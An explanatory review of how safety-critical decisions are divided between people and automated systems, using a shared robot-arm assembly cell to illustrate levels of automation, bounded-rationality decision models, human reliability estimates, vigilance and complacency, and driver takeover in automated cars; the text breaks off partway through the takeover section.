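# Dividing safety-critical decisions between people and robots when both have limited reasoning capacity

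## What does it mean to divide safety-critical decisions between people and machines?

Function allocation is the assignment of tasks and decisions to people and machines. A machine here is any robot or other automated system, including an AI model, that senses, decides or acts. Pilots and autopilots, reactor operators and protection systems, and doctors and diagnostic software all divide work in this way, whether or not anyone designed the division. A decision is safety-critical if an error or delay in making it can cause death, injury or major damage.

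Suppose a worker and a robot arm build gearboxes in a shared assembly cell. The arm lifts each heavy housing from a rack onto the bench, and the worker seats the bearings and tightens the bolts. The worker drops a bearing and reaches across the arm's path to catch it. Someone or something must notice the hand, recognize that it is a hand in danger and not a shadow, choose whether the arm should stop, slow down, swing wide or continue, and carry out that choice. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, calls these steps information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. A designer can assign each step to a different party.

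Suppose the gripper is 1.2 metres from the hand and moving towards it at 1 metre per second, and the arm needs 0.2 metres to stop once it brakes. The arm can travel 1 metre, which takes one second, before it must start braking. That second is the time budget, the time between the first sign of danger and the last moment at which action can still prevent harm.

The worker probably could not save the hand by hitting a stop button. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) puts the lag between nerve and muscle at about half a second in every human being, which leaves half a second to notice, interpret and choose. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) cites an older flight experiment in which pilots were blindfolded until they were disoriented, then had to level the aircraft using either their instruments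 or a view of the ground. On average they took 1.55 seconds to start moving the controls with the instruments in view and 1.35 seconds with the ground in view. Either time would be too long for the worker. The comparison between a cockpit and a factory is loose, but a worker watching a falling bearing is more like those pilots than like someone poised over a button.

The arm's controller is also limited. It may detect the hand only when a camera delivers its next image, and it may need more than a second to compute a safe path around the worker. In that case, simply stopping is better because the arm can do it in time. The person and the controller therefore both show what Herbert Simon called bounded rationality, which is decision-making by an agent with limited information, time, memory or computation.

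### Who has the final word

Decision authority is the power to make a decision take effect, even if another agent objects. An agent can be fast enough to decide without having this authority. In the cell, the wiring largely determines who has it. If the red button cuts power to the motors, the worker can halt the arm whatever its controller has computed. If a light curtain (a row of beams across the opening) triggers the brakes, the arm stops even while the worker is pressing "run".

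*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, introduced a scale for describing how people and machines divide decisions and actions. The scale runs from fully manual to fully automatic, and each position on it is called a level of automation. The version in common use has ten levels.

| Level | What the machine does |
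|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Sets out all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person on request |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person if it decides to |
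| 10 | Decides and acts alone, whatever the person wants |

Inagaki places the point where the person loses the final say between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the machine acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action. In a cell with a one-second time budget, a level 5 arm would wait for approval to brake, and the approval would come after the arm had hit the worker. The veto at level 6 would be of little use, because a window long enough for the worker to respond would take up the time in which braking helps.

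After a stop, the controller can wait a minute for approval to restart the arm, because a stationary arm rarely hurts anybody. A designer might reasonably put stopping at level 7 and restarting at level 5 in the same robot. Levels can also differ between the stages of a decision, from noticing to acting. The collision-avoidance system on airliners detects and interprets a converging aircraft by itself but only advises the crew to climb or descend, which Inagaki places at level 4. The pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds.

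Many engineers hold that a human must always keep final authority, but this principle has costs. Inagaki describes simulations of a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant that compared levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the emergency steps, and level 7 put the lightest mental load on the operator. Level 5, the only one of the three that preserves the principle, was best on neither measure, though the operators were simulated too. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review of 123 works by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, found overwhelming support for "moderate" automation, which in the literature means levels 5 and 6. That recommendation therefore includes one level that keeps final authority with the human and one that does not.

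A level on the scale also does not predict how people will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that models of this kind may not describe operators in complex systems, and that predictions often differ from real-life observations. Cummings offers a modest defense of the scale, saying that nobody meant it as a rigid design rule but that it gave engineers a language for arguing about competing designs.

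### Working together, taking turns

Authority also depends on whether the person and machine act at the same time or take turns. When they share control, both work on a single function at once. The arm might bear the weight of a housing while the worker steers it onto its pins, or the worker might set the position while the arm controls the speed of descent. When they trade control, only one is responsible at a time. For example, the worker switches the arm to manual, frees a jammed part and hands control back. Trading needs rules, often unnecessary in sharing, for when control passes, who receives it and who decides that it should pass. Researchers still disagree about which approach better avoids the pitfalls of automation in cars, and *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents the question as a debate.

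An allocation can also be static or adaptive. Under a static allocation, the arm always lifts and the worker always bolts, even at the end of a double shift. An adaptive allocation changes according to stated criteria. Dickerson and colleagues describe a two-stage method for device assembly that would suit the cell well. An algorithm first estimates how demanding each task is and divides the tasks between person and robot. The system then tracks the person's completion times and errors. If the person slows down or makes too many mistakes, the robot takes on more tasks, and the original division returns once performance recovers.

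An adaptive allocation shifts work between person and machine to protect performance or safety, or to keep the person's workload manageable. Not every shift is adaptive in this sense. Inagaki gives the example of pilots who have prepared an automatic landing when the wind changes and the controller sends them to a runway without the equipment for one. The crew takes over only because the automation cannot do the job, and their workload is already high. An adaptive scheme also needs a trigger for shifting work. A designer can use a critical event, such as a hand crossing the light curtain, which is simple to detect but does not show whether the worker is fresh or exhausted. Measuring the worker's errors or heart rate fits the individual better, but it requires constant surveillance and detects trouble only after it has begun. A model that forecasts overload would allow work to be shifted earlier,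 if someone could build a good one.

The laboratory results that Inagaki collects are mixed on whether the person or the machine should decide when to turn on automation. In one experiment, people managed simultaneous tasks more efficiently when they decided for themselves whether to use it. In others, computer-initiated help worked better when workload could jump without warning, and tired participants tended not to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to. William Rouse, who developed the idea of adaptive aid in the 1970s, had already recognized the underlying problem, that the person who most needs help has the least attention left to request it. Most of the papers that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed nevertheless favor letting the human operator decide, partly to avoid unpleasant surprises.

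Some recent proposals add further criteria. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024) proposes assigning work using a running score of each teammate's capability, predictability and integrity, so the most capable agent may lose a task to one its teammates trust more. The idea has been tested on four software agents in a simulated maze, which is limited evidence for how it would work in a factory.

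### The Fitts list

All these schemes need some basis for assigning a task to a person or a machine. Following Rouse, Inagaki distinguishes three approaches designers take. Some automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, who in the cell would clear jams and watch the arm. Others assign each task to whichever side costs less. The third and most famous approach is to compare the abilities of people and machines and assign each task to the better performer.

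The comparison between people and machines goes back to Fitts and colleagues, ten psychologists who were planning research for American air traffic control. They judged that people were better than the machines of 1951 at six things: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from cases to a general rule), and exercising judgement. Machines were better at five: responding quickly with smooth and precise force, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (which includes calculation), and doing many things at once. They added that they could not foresee what machines people might one day build.

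On this basis, the cell is fairly easy to design. The arm lifts, the light curtain detects hands, and the worker deals with any housing that will not seat properly.

Critics reply that this treats people and machines as interchangeable parts. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA abbreviates "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that automation changes the nature of human work, so a list of who does what misses its main effect. When the arm in the cell takes over the lifting, the worker must now watch the arm, anticipate its next move, notice when the gripper slips, and still know how to seat a housing by hand if the arm fails. None of that work existed before, and none of the eleven entries covers it. The worker's abilities also change, since somebody who no longer handles housings may lose the ability to recognize a bad one by feel. Dekker and Woods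 want designers to ask instead how to make people and automation "get along together."

The criticism of the list is fair, but it is rather unfair to Fitts and colleagues. In the same chapter, they called people poor monitors of machines, warned that pilots who rely on an autopilot may lose their manual skill, and doubted that anyone could step into an emergency without having followed the traffic beforehand. They wanted machines to monitor people instead, with equipment that would, for instance, prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Later designers who copied the eleven entries left out most of this.

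Inagaki reports that several authors also criticize the list for being too general and containing no numbers. To apply it properly, a designer needs data on how well this worker and this arm perform this task in these conditions, and such data mostly do not exist.

Yet a designer still has to decide whether the arm or the worker lifts the housing, and advice about getting along does not answer that. Cummings, who taught engineers for more than a decade, observes that most of them have little training in human behaviour, want clear criteria, and tend to automate as much as possible. Without a comparison of what people and machines do well, they are likely to follow that tendency. Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the 1978 study, suggested a compromise that Inagaki quotes, which is to drop the contest between human and machine but keep the facts about what each does best, because the two complement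 each other. Cummings offers a sharper first test, automating a task if uncertainty is low and the sensors are reliable. Braking when a sensor beam is broken passes easily, while working out why a housing will not seat does not. This seems the right way to use a comparison. It gives the designer a provisional answer, but the designer must then list the new work that answer creates and allocate that too.

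Parts of Fitts and colleagues' list of what people do better than machines are out of date. They wrote that nobody had succeeded in building a machine that could reason inductively, but machine learning now does this by deriving general patterns from masses of examples. People have also lost their advantage in long-term storage and recall and in much of pattern perception, although Cummings wrote as recently as 2014 that computer vision lagged far behind human sight. AI models that draw up and revise their own plans can now do much of the improvising that the list assigned to people. Detecting faint signals depends more on sensors than on AI.

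Of the strengths the list gave to people, judgement remains. Dickerson and colleagues accept that AI now rivals or exceeds people at some tasks once thought uniquely human, but they hold that machines cannot yet exercise judgement and expertise. Nearly all the papers they reviewed on keeping people involved recommend reserving decisions for a person, though most of those papers predate today's AI models, so their agreement is better evidence about older automation than about current systems. The machine's half of the list has also dated. The psychologists of 1951 assumed that machines were fast and consistent, which is still true of the simple circuit that drives the brakes, but a large AI model can reason for several seconds before answering and may answer the same question differently the next time.

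The designer of the cell has to divide decisions between the worker and the robot arm in a way that respects the limits of both. The worker can attend closely to only one thing at a time, and the arm's controller can do only a limited amount of computation in the second available. The designer also has to verify, before anyone reaches for a falling bearing, that the worker's hand and the gripper will stay apart despite these limits.

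## How can limited reasoning be written into a decision rule?

In classical decision theory, a person lists the options, estimates how likely each outcome is under each option, and takes the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. This rule ignores the time and effort that estimating takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who noted in the 1960s that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that adding the time and effort of thinking to the theory would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

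In the assembly cell, the gripper keeps moving while the decision-maker thinks, and the distance it covers is the penalty for thinking. Researchers have built this penalty into the decision rule in four places: the standard an option must meet, the decision to keep thinking, the choice of program, and the probability of making each choice.

### Accepting the first good enough option

Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, divided outcomes into satisfactory ones, with value 1, and unsatisfactory ones, with value 0. The boundary between them is the aspiration level. The agent examines options one at a time and takes the first option a for which

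V(s) = 1 for every outcome s that a might lead to.

Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. In Simon's example, a house seller regards $15,000 as acceptable. The seller would prefer $25,000, but offers arrive one by one, and a refused buyer may not return. Simon also tried the idea on two chess positions. There are about 10²⁴ legal continuations over the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, but he had to examine fewer than 100 because he looked only for a clearly winning line.

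The word "every" makes the rule cautious, which suits a robot arm. Its controller could test candidate paths in order and take the first that keeps the gripper clear of the hand wherever the hand might move. Simon also allows several minimum standards, all of which an option must meet, so a faster path could not make up for too little clearance.

A satisfactory option may not exist. Simon suggests searching more widely or lowering the aspiration level when the search goes badly. A house seller can accept a lower price with little harm, but a robot arm that accepts less clearance because it has found no safe path is dangerous. The designer should keep the minimum clearance fixed, let only the production target fall, and include stopping among the options.

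Satisficing also assumes that somebody has set the level sensibly. Simon worked out the best acceptance price for each day of the house sale, which is the price the seller can expect on average after refusing that day's offers and choosing the best acceptance prices from then on. Calculating this requires almost complete knowledge of the probabilities of all future offers. Simon thought a real seller would start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust it.

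### Thinking for another minute

A fixed standard takes no account of what more thinking might reveal. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, put a value on the thinking itself. When benefits and costs simply add up, the expected value of computing for a further time t is

EVC(t) = (expected utility of the best action after computing − utility of the best action now) − cost of the delay.

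Their example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has difficulty breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure, and a machine must recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. Ventilating her needlessly exposes her to pneumonia, and she may be hard to wean off the ventilator, while untreated respiratory failure may stop her heart.

Suppose outcomes are scored from 0 to 100. Ventilating a patient scores 80 if she is in respiratory failure and 60 if she is not. Leaving her alone scores 0 if she is in failure and 100 if she is not. If p is the probability of failure, ventilation has an expected score of 60 + 20p and leaving her alone has an expected score of 100 − 100p, so ventilation is better when p is above one third. The machine's first rough estimate of p is 0.4, which gives ventilation 68 and leaving her alone 60. A full calculation is expected to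 move the estimate to 0.7 or 0.1, with equal chances. At 0.7 the machine would recommend ventilation, which scores 74, and at 0.1 it would recommend leaving her alone, which scores 90. The average is 82, so if the full calculation took no time, using it would score 14 points more than acting on the rough estimate.

Real calculations take time. If the value of ventilating a patient in failure drops by 10 points a minute, a calculation lasting t minutes yields 82 − 3.5t points on average. The machine should run the calculation if it takes less than four minutes and otherwise recommend the ventilator at once.

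Under the rule that Horvitz and colleagues give, an agent stops thinking only when no further amount of computing would bring a net benefit. People often shorten this theory to a rule of thumb in which the agent keeps thinking only while another second gains more than it loses. The shortened rule can stop the agent too early. If a calculation takes three minutes and gives no result until it ends, the first minute loses 4 points and gains nothing, yet finishing is worth 3.5 points more than acting immediately.

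The machine needs a prediction of how far its own estimate is likely to move, which it might learn from records of earlier problems. It also needs time to work out how much further calculation is worth. Horvitz and colleagues acknowledge that this overhead can be large and suggest working out the stopping policy in advance. Reasoning about one's own reasoning is usually called *metareasoning*. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* reports that earlier studies relied on simplifications and approximations, and that several used offline learning.

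### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the overhead by moving the optimization to the designer's desk. A perfectly rational chess program would choose the best move in every position, but no computer can find that move before its clock runs out. They therefore ask which program does best on a given computer:

l* = the program l, among all those that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E).

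V is the average utility of the outcomes when the program runs on that machine in the environments E. A bounded-optimal program may choose badly in a particular case, as long as no other program would do better on average on the same machine.

In the simplest setting, the designer has several decision procedures, each with a known running time t and a known quality q, the average reward from following its advice. With a fixed deadline, the best procedure is the highest-quality one that finishes in time. If each second of delay instead reduces the reward by c, the best procedure is the one with the highest q − ct.

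When a deadline is uncertain, running several procedures in sequence can be worthwhile. Russell and Subramanian give an example with procedures of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 that take two, five and seven seconds, and a deadline equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. The seven-second procedure alone gives an average quality of 0.21, because it finishes in time in only 30 percent of cases. Running the two-second procedure and then the five-second one gives an average of 0.25. The five-second procedure alone also averages 0.25, but it leaves the machine without an answer half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for the pair. In a simulated mail sorter, the best sequence of neural networks outperformed the best single network by about 7 percent at the most productive sorting speed, with no extra computing power.

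These results depend on conditions that a factory meets only partly. The designer must know the qualities and running times, there must be a signal when an uncertain deadline arrives, and no decision can affect the next. The last condition may not hold in the cell, because a worker who has seen the arm stop needlessly ten times in a morning may start reaching across it more freely.

### Choosing with some probability of error

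Satisficing, the value of computation and bounded optimality all describe how an agent might reason. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe instead how often a limited agent makes each choice. They start from a default policy p₀, the probabilities with which the agent would choose if it did not think at all. Thinking shifts these probabilities to p, and the shift has a cost. Ortega and Braun require that the cost depend only on probabilities, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that less likely results cost more. Only a logarithm meets these requirements, and the agent then maximizes

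Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)].

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent has moved from its default. The number β sets the price of thinking, and a high β means that thinking is cheap. The best probabilities are

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z,

where Z makes them add up to 1. At β = 0 the agent simply follows its default, and as β grows it approaches the perfect chooser of classical theory.

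Suppose a hand is in the arm's path, so that stopping has utility 1 and continuing has utility 0, and that the agent's default is to do either with equal probability. The chance of stopping is exp(β)/(exp(β) + 1), which is 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 3. The default matters as much as β does:

| Default chance of stopping | Chance of stopping at β = 1 | Chance of stopping at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
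| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

A crude agent with a strong default towards stopping protects the hand slightly better than a careful agent with no default. But it loses production, because it still stops 77 percent of the time when the path is clear and continuing has utility 1.

Ortega and Braun also show that β behaves much like a number of samples. Suppose an agent draws options at random from an even default and keeps the best one it has seen. It has a 75 percent chance of finding "stop" within two draws and a 94 percent chance within four. In their own example, the agent draws numbered balls from an urn to find a high number and loses 0.02 for each draw. Each extra draw helps less than the one before, and the agent does best to quit after about 35.

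Economists have a closely related theory called rational inattention, in which people choose how much information to take in, and taking in more requires more attention. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) measures that attention by the divergence from a prior belief. On this account, a worker who expects the arm to behave as usual needs no attention to keep believing it, but does need attention to discover that it is behaving differently today.

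### When the cruder agent should decide

The β model and Russell and Subramanian's rule for penalizing delay combine into a simple test for allocating a decision. Suppose a fast agent with β = 1 takes 0.1 seconds to judge whether a hand is in the path, and a slow agent with β = 3 takes 0.7 seconds. With even defaults, the fast agent is right 73 percent of the time and the slow agent 95 percent. The slow agent is 0.22 more accurate but takes 0.6 seconds longer, so it should decide as long as the penalty per second of delay is below 0.22/0.6, or about 0.37. If the penalty is 0.2, the slow agent scores 0.81 and the fast one 0.71. If it is 0.5, the slow agent scores 0.60 and the fast one 0.68, so the fast agent should decide.

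A hard deadline can determine which agent should decide without that calculation. In the original cell, the time budget was one second, and both agents would finish within it. If the hand first appears 0.7 metres from the gripper instead of 1.2, only half a second remains before the arm must brake, and the slow agent would decide too late, despite its better judgement. The designer could also use both agents, letting the fast one brake and the slow one release the brake later, since a needless stop is easy to undo. The arm can still hit the hand if the fast agent fails to brake, which is a good reason to make that agent lean heavily towards stopping by default.

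### Does β explain anything?

An engineer can fit β to a worker's record and reproduce how often the worker errs, but the fit describes those errors and may not carry over to the next task. β appears in the formula only multiplied by utility, so a careless person with a lot at stake looks the same as a careful person with little at stake. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe the same ambiguity in a law student who fails an exam. If the student has a poor memory and reads slowly, we blame ability, but if the student is known to be brilliant, we suspect a lack of interest. They want models that predict which decisions are too hard for a person or machine with given resources, which a fitted β alone does not do.

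Multiplying the utilities in the cell by ten, because a crushed hand matters far more than a spoiled gearbox, makes the agent with β = 1 stop 99.995 percent of the time. No worker's reflexes improve that much when the stakes rise. An engineer who fits β to trivial errors and then enters realistic utilities for injuries would therefore get a prediction that is far too optimistic.

Adding an option can also cause trouble. If the agent with β = 1 gets a second way of continuing, on a slightly different path and also worth 0, and the three defaults are kept equal, its chance of stopping falls from 0.73 to 0.58, although the danger has not changed. Critics of such models have long objected to this property, which they call the independence of irrelevant alternatives because the ratio between the chances of two options stays the same whatever else is on offer. Ortega and Braun answer that a new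 option may change the default, and perhaps β as well. That is reasonable, but it gives the modeller more numbers to adjust after the fact.

People also err in consistent directions, which random noise cannot explain. In one version of the Allais paradox, most people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance divided by four, so the same prize has the higher expected utility in both. A noisy chooser with an even default would therefore favour the same prize both times. Ortega and Braun concede that their framework does not explain the paradox as straightforwardly as it explains people's dislike of unknown odds, and they suggest that β may change with the context.

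The best reply to the charge about consistent errors comes from resource-rational analysis, a research programme in cognitive science. Its practitioners assume that people make nearly the best use of limited computing power, and work out which mistakes would follow. People clearly economize. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it examined 200 million positions a second, and Kasparov perhaps three. Critch and Krueger cite Griffiths and colleagues, who argued in 2015 that models of human thinking should account for computational limits. A person who economizes need not make random mistakes. After a thousand uneventful shifts, a worker's default may lean nine to one towards carrying on, as in the first row of the table. Even with β = 3, the worker then fails to stop 31 percent of the time, always erring in the same direction.

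This solves the model's problem only if researchers measure the default and β separately, for instance by recording how often hazards occur and by varying the time allowed, and then use them to predict behaviour in a new situation. Otherwise the default is one more parameter to fit.

### What if the best allocation is too hard to compute?

An agent that tried to make the best use of its limited thinking would face a harder problem than an agent without limits, because it would also have to account for those limits. It would then have to decide how long to spend on that problem, and so on without end. Ortega and Braun avoid this regress by assuming that the agent knows nothing about its limits. It searches at random until its resources run out, and only an outside observer uses β to describe the result.

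In Russell and Subramanian's approach, the designer does the optimizing before the machine runs. This can still take a lot of work when the deadline is uncertain. John Binder showed that in the worst case the work grows exponentially if the designer can only query the deadline's distribution point by point. Russell and Subramanian also offer a method that takes less work. The machine runs a series of programs designed for deadlines of one unit of time, then two, four, eight and so on, until the deadline signal arrives. On a computer four times as fast, this does at least as well as a program tailored to the actual deadlines. A designer who cannot work out the right schedule can therefore compensate by buying a faster processor, but cannot speed up the human worker in the same way.

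Researchers who study heuristics, or simple rules of thumb, reject the optimum as a starting point. Gerd Gigerenzer, one of them, argues that in most natural situations neither a brain nor a computer can find it. Take-the-best, a standard heuristic, checks clues in a fixed order and decides on the first one that separates the options. In the cell, the controller would stop if the light curtain were broken, and would check the camera image only if it were not. Nobody has to estimate utilities or β, and an engineer can time each step exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such rules rank their clues so that lower ones never outweigh a higher one. This is useful when the top clue signals a hand in the machinery, though it would be a poor way to compare job offers. The rule works only where the clues are reliable, so the designer must test it where it will run.

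The heuristics researchers seem to be right about the controller, because it needs a rule it can compute in time. The optimum is still useful to the designer, who has weeks to work out how much worse a simple rule performs.

### Judging AI agents by what they had to work with

A fair standard is more urgent for today's AI agents because they devise their own plans while running. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, proposes judging their decisions relative to the information, time and resources they had. By this standard, an agent might act correctly and still fail to reach its goal. One possible test is a satisficing criterion, a threshold that the agent's results must exceed given its resources. Another is a bound on regret, V* − V, where V* is what the best policy with full information would achieve and V is what the agent achieves. Foster says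 the formal foundations of satisficing correctness still need fundamental work.

A resource-relative standard suits plan quality and production speed, but it would excuse too much if applied to injuries. Foster avoids this by adding a safety envelope, a set of states that the agent must never leave, whatever its goal. It may be intractable to prove that an AI agent will never devise a plan that leaves the envelope, so Foster recommends enforcing it from outside with a small trusted mechanism. The envelope applies however slow the agent's processor is. If a controller hits a hand because it could not find the hand in time, it may have made the best decision its hardware allowed, but the designer who chose that hardware still built an unsafe cell.

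## How quickly and reliably can people decide or take over control?

Human reliability analysis is a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at a task and how much their failures add to the risk of an accident. It began in the 1950s with studies of aircraft weapons and spread to nuclear power in the 1970s. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, divides the work into three phases. The analyst identifies the errors people could make, adds them to a risk model of the whole plant, and gives each error a probability.

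The last phase is the hardest to measure. An engineer can test a thousand identical pumps until they fail, but a control-room crew improves with practice, performs worse when tired, and rarely faces the same emergency twice.

### Diagnosing a fault in a control room

The best-known numbers come from *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, draft 1980, final edition 1983). The final edition contains a time-reliability curve, which shows the chance that the crew has still not worked out what is wrong at a given time after the alarms went off. The standard curve for a single abnormal event is as follows.

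| Minutes since the alarms | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed the event |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.001 |
| 60 | 0.0001 |

Between 10 and 30 minutes of diagnosis time, each additional ten minutes cuts the chance of failure to a tenth. After that, the same reduction takes half an hour. The curve covers only diagnosis, so the analyst has to subtract the time needed to act. If a valve must be open 25 minutes after the alarms and a motor opens it in 5 minutes, the crew has 20 minutes to diagnose the fault and a 1 percent chance of failing to do so in time. If someone must walk to the valve and turn it by hand, which takes 15 minutes, the crew has only 10 minutes for diagnosis and the chance of failure rises to 10 percent. Fitting a motor would therefore reduce the chance of a failed diagnosis as much as ten more minutes of warning would.

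These round numbers are much less certain than they look. To measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 directly, researchers would have to watch tens of thousands of crews in real emergencies, and there have not been that many emergencies. Swain and Guttmann relied on expert judgement instead. They gave the value at 30 minutes an error factor of 10, so the true chance of failure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.01. The engineering consultancy Jensen Hughes, which still finds much of their handbook useful, notes that Swain and Guttmann themselves recognized the curve as "wildly speculative".

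The curve also accounts only for time, although a crew that has settled on the wrong explanation may keep to it for an hour. Kelly and Boring report that 40 NRC inspection teams investigating plant incidents found problems with procedures in 65 percent of cases and excessive workload in only 10 percent.

A newer NRC method separates the two ways of failing. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, combine them like this:

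P(failure) = 1 − (1 − Pₜ)(1 − P꜀).

Pₜ is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available, and P꜀ is the chance that people get it wrong even with enough time. To find Pₜ, the analyst needs the full distribution of times that different people would require. In one NRC example, about workers in a confined space, the analysts compared a bell curve of time required with 60 seconds available. If such workers need 40 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10, about 2.3 percent of them would run out of time. If another 1 percent would misread the situation, the total chance of failure is 3.3 percent. If the average were 50 seconds instead, the total would be nearly 17 percent. Someone who compared only the averages with the time available would have judged both groups fast enough.

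P꜀ depends on conditions that the NRC calls performance-influencing factors, such as an unfamiliar scenario, interruptions, mental fatigue or missing information. To support the estimates, the NRC has collected data on human error in 27 tables, two of which cover the uncertainty in how long a task takes. The process still involves expert judgment. In a related method for reactors running at power, the NRC took the error probabilities from a panel of experts. When Pacific Northwest National Laboratory evaluated the basis for estimating Pₜ, it also gathered its evidence by asking experts about required and available times.

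The newer approach is still an improvement, mainly because it helps engineers identify what to fix. More warning time lowers Pₜ but does little about a misleading display, which raises P꜀. Under either method, designers have little reason to rely on people when only seconds are available. On the handbook's curve, a designer cannot count on a crew to diagnose anything in the first minute.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

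The curve starts from an alarm. In many jobs there is no alarm, and a person has to notice unprompted that something is wrong.

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this problem for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines late in their watches. His participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face one step per second. Twelve times each half-hour it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26 percent in the second, and the rate then rose slowly to 28 percent. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. Most of it happened within an hour, so a designer cannot prevent it just by shortening an eight-hour shift to six.

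Unlike Mackworth's observers, people who supervise automation usually have other work, and they learn to trust the machine. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested the effect of that trust in 1993 with a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected most faults. They also had to catch the faults the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. People caught 82 percent of the missed faults when reliability varied but only 33 percent when it was constant. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they did well in both conditions.

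Researchers call this drop in checking complacency, though the word is a bit harsh. Resource-rational analysis would predict that someone with three tasks and little time will save effort by not checking a system that has worked for the past twenty minutes. But not checking seems just as sensible on the day the system fails. Complacency may well be worse outside the laboratory, because the laboratory system missed faults far more often than a certified autopilot would.

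People are more likely to miss hazards, even obvious ones, when hazards are rare. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes two experiments in which participants watched very short clips of road scenes. When half the clips contained a hazard, younger participants needed about a quarter of a second of footage to judge correctly 80 percent of the time, and older participants needed somewhat under half a second. When only one clip in a hundred contained a hazard, participants missed 57 percent of the hazards.

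When something goes wrong, a person who has stopped following the process must first find out what state it is in. Human-factors researchers call this being out of the loop. Endsley and Kiris demonstrated it in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system gave varying amounts of help and then failed. People who had been passively accepting its decisions understood the situation less well and took longer to decide for themselves. The researchers attributed this mainly to passivity, and found that people who kept more control over the decisions lost less understanding.

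Lisanne Bainbridge had connected these points in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to replace them with automation, but leave them the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators must then watch the machine and take over when it fails. Fitts and colleagues had already warned that people are poor monitors and may lose manual skills they stop using. To take over, operators also need to know the current state of the plant, which they learn by controlling it. Yet the machine hands over control when something unusual has happened, so the operator needs more skill than the routine job required.

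Bainbridge also saw that early results could mislead, because the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand for years and their successors would not have that experience. The plants that least often need intervention may therefore need to spend the most on training.

Automation can still improve safety overall when it erodes the operator's skill. Suppose a practised operator makes a fatal mistake once in 1,000 tasks. A machine takes over and returns one task in 10,000 to the operator, who is now out of practice and fails at half of those. The combined rate is one in 20,000, a twentyfold improvement. Bainbridge's argument refutes the claim, common in safety documents, that a human supervisor is a reliable second barrier behind the machine. In this example, the supervisor's success rate falls from 99.9 percent to 50 percent.

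### Taking over a moving car

Researchers have measured takeover, when a person resumes control from a machine, far more thoroughly in cars than anywhere else. The car industry uses a different scale of automation from Sheridan and Verplank's, set by the engineering body SAE International. At SAE level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request.

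In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and reads, plays a game or does nothing while the car drives itself. Then a tone sounds, a light flashes or the seat vibrates, often because a crashed vehicle is blocking the lane ahead. The volunteer has to notice the signal, understand it, choose what to do, get hands and feet back to the controls, and brake or steer. Researchers measure the time from the signal until the pedal or wheel moves beyond a set threshold, for instance 2 degrees of steering or 10 percent of the brake pedal's travel.

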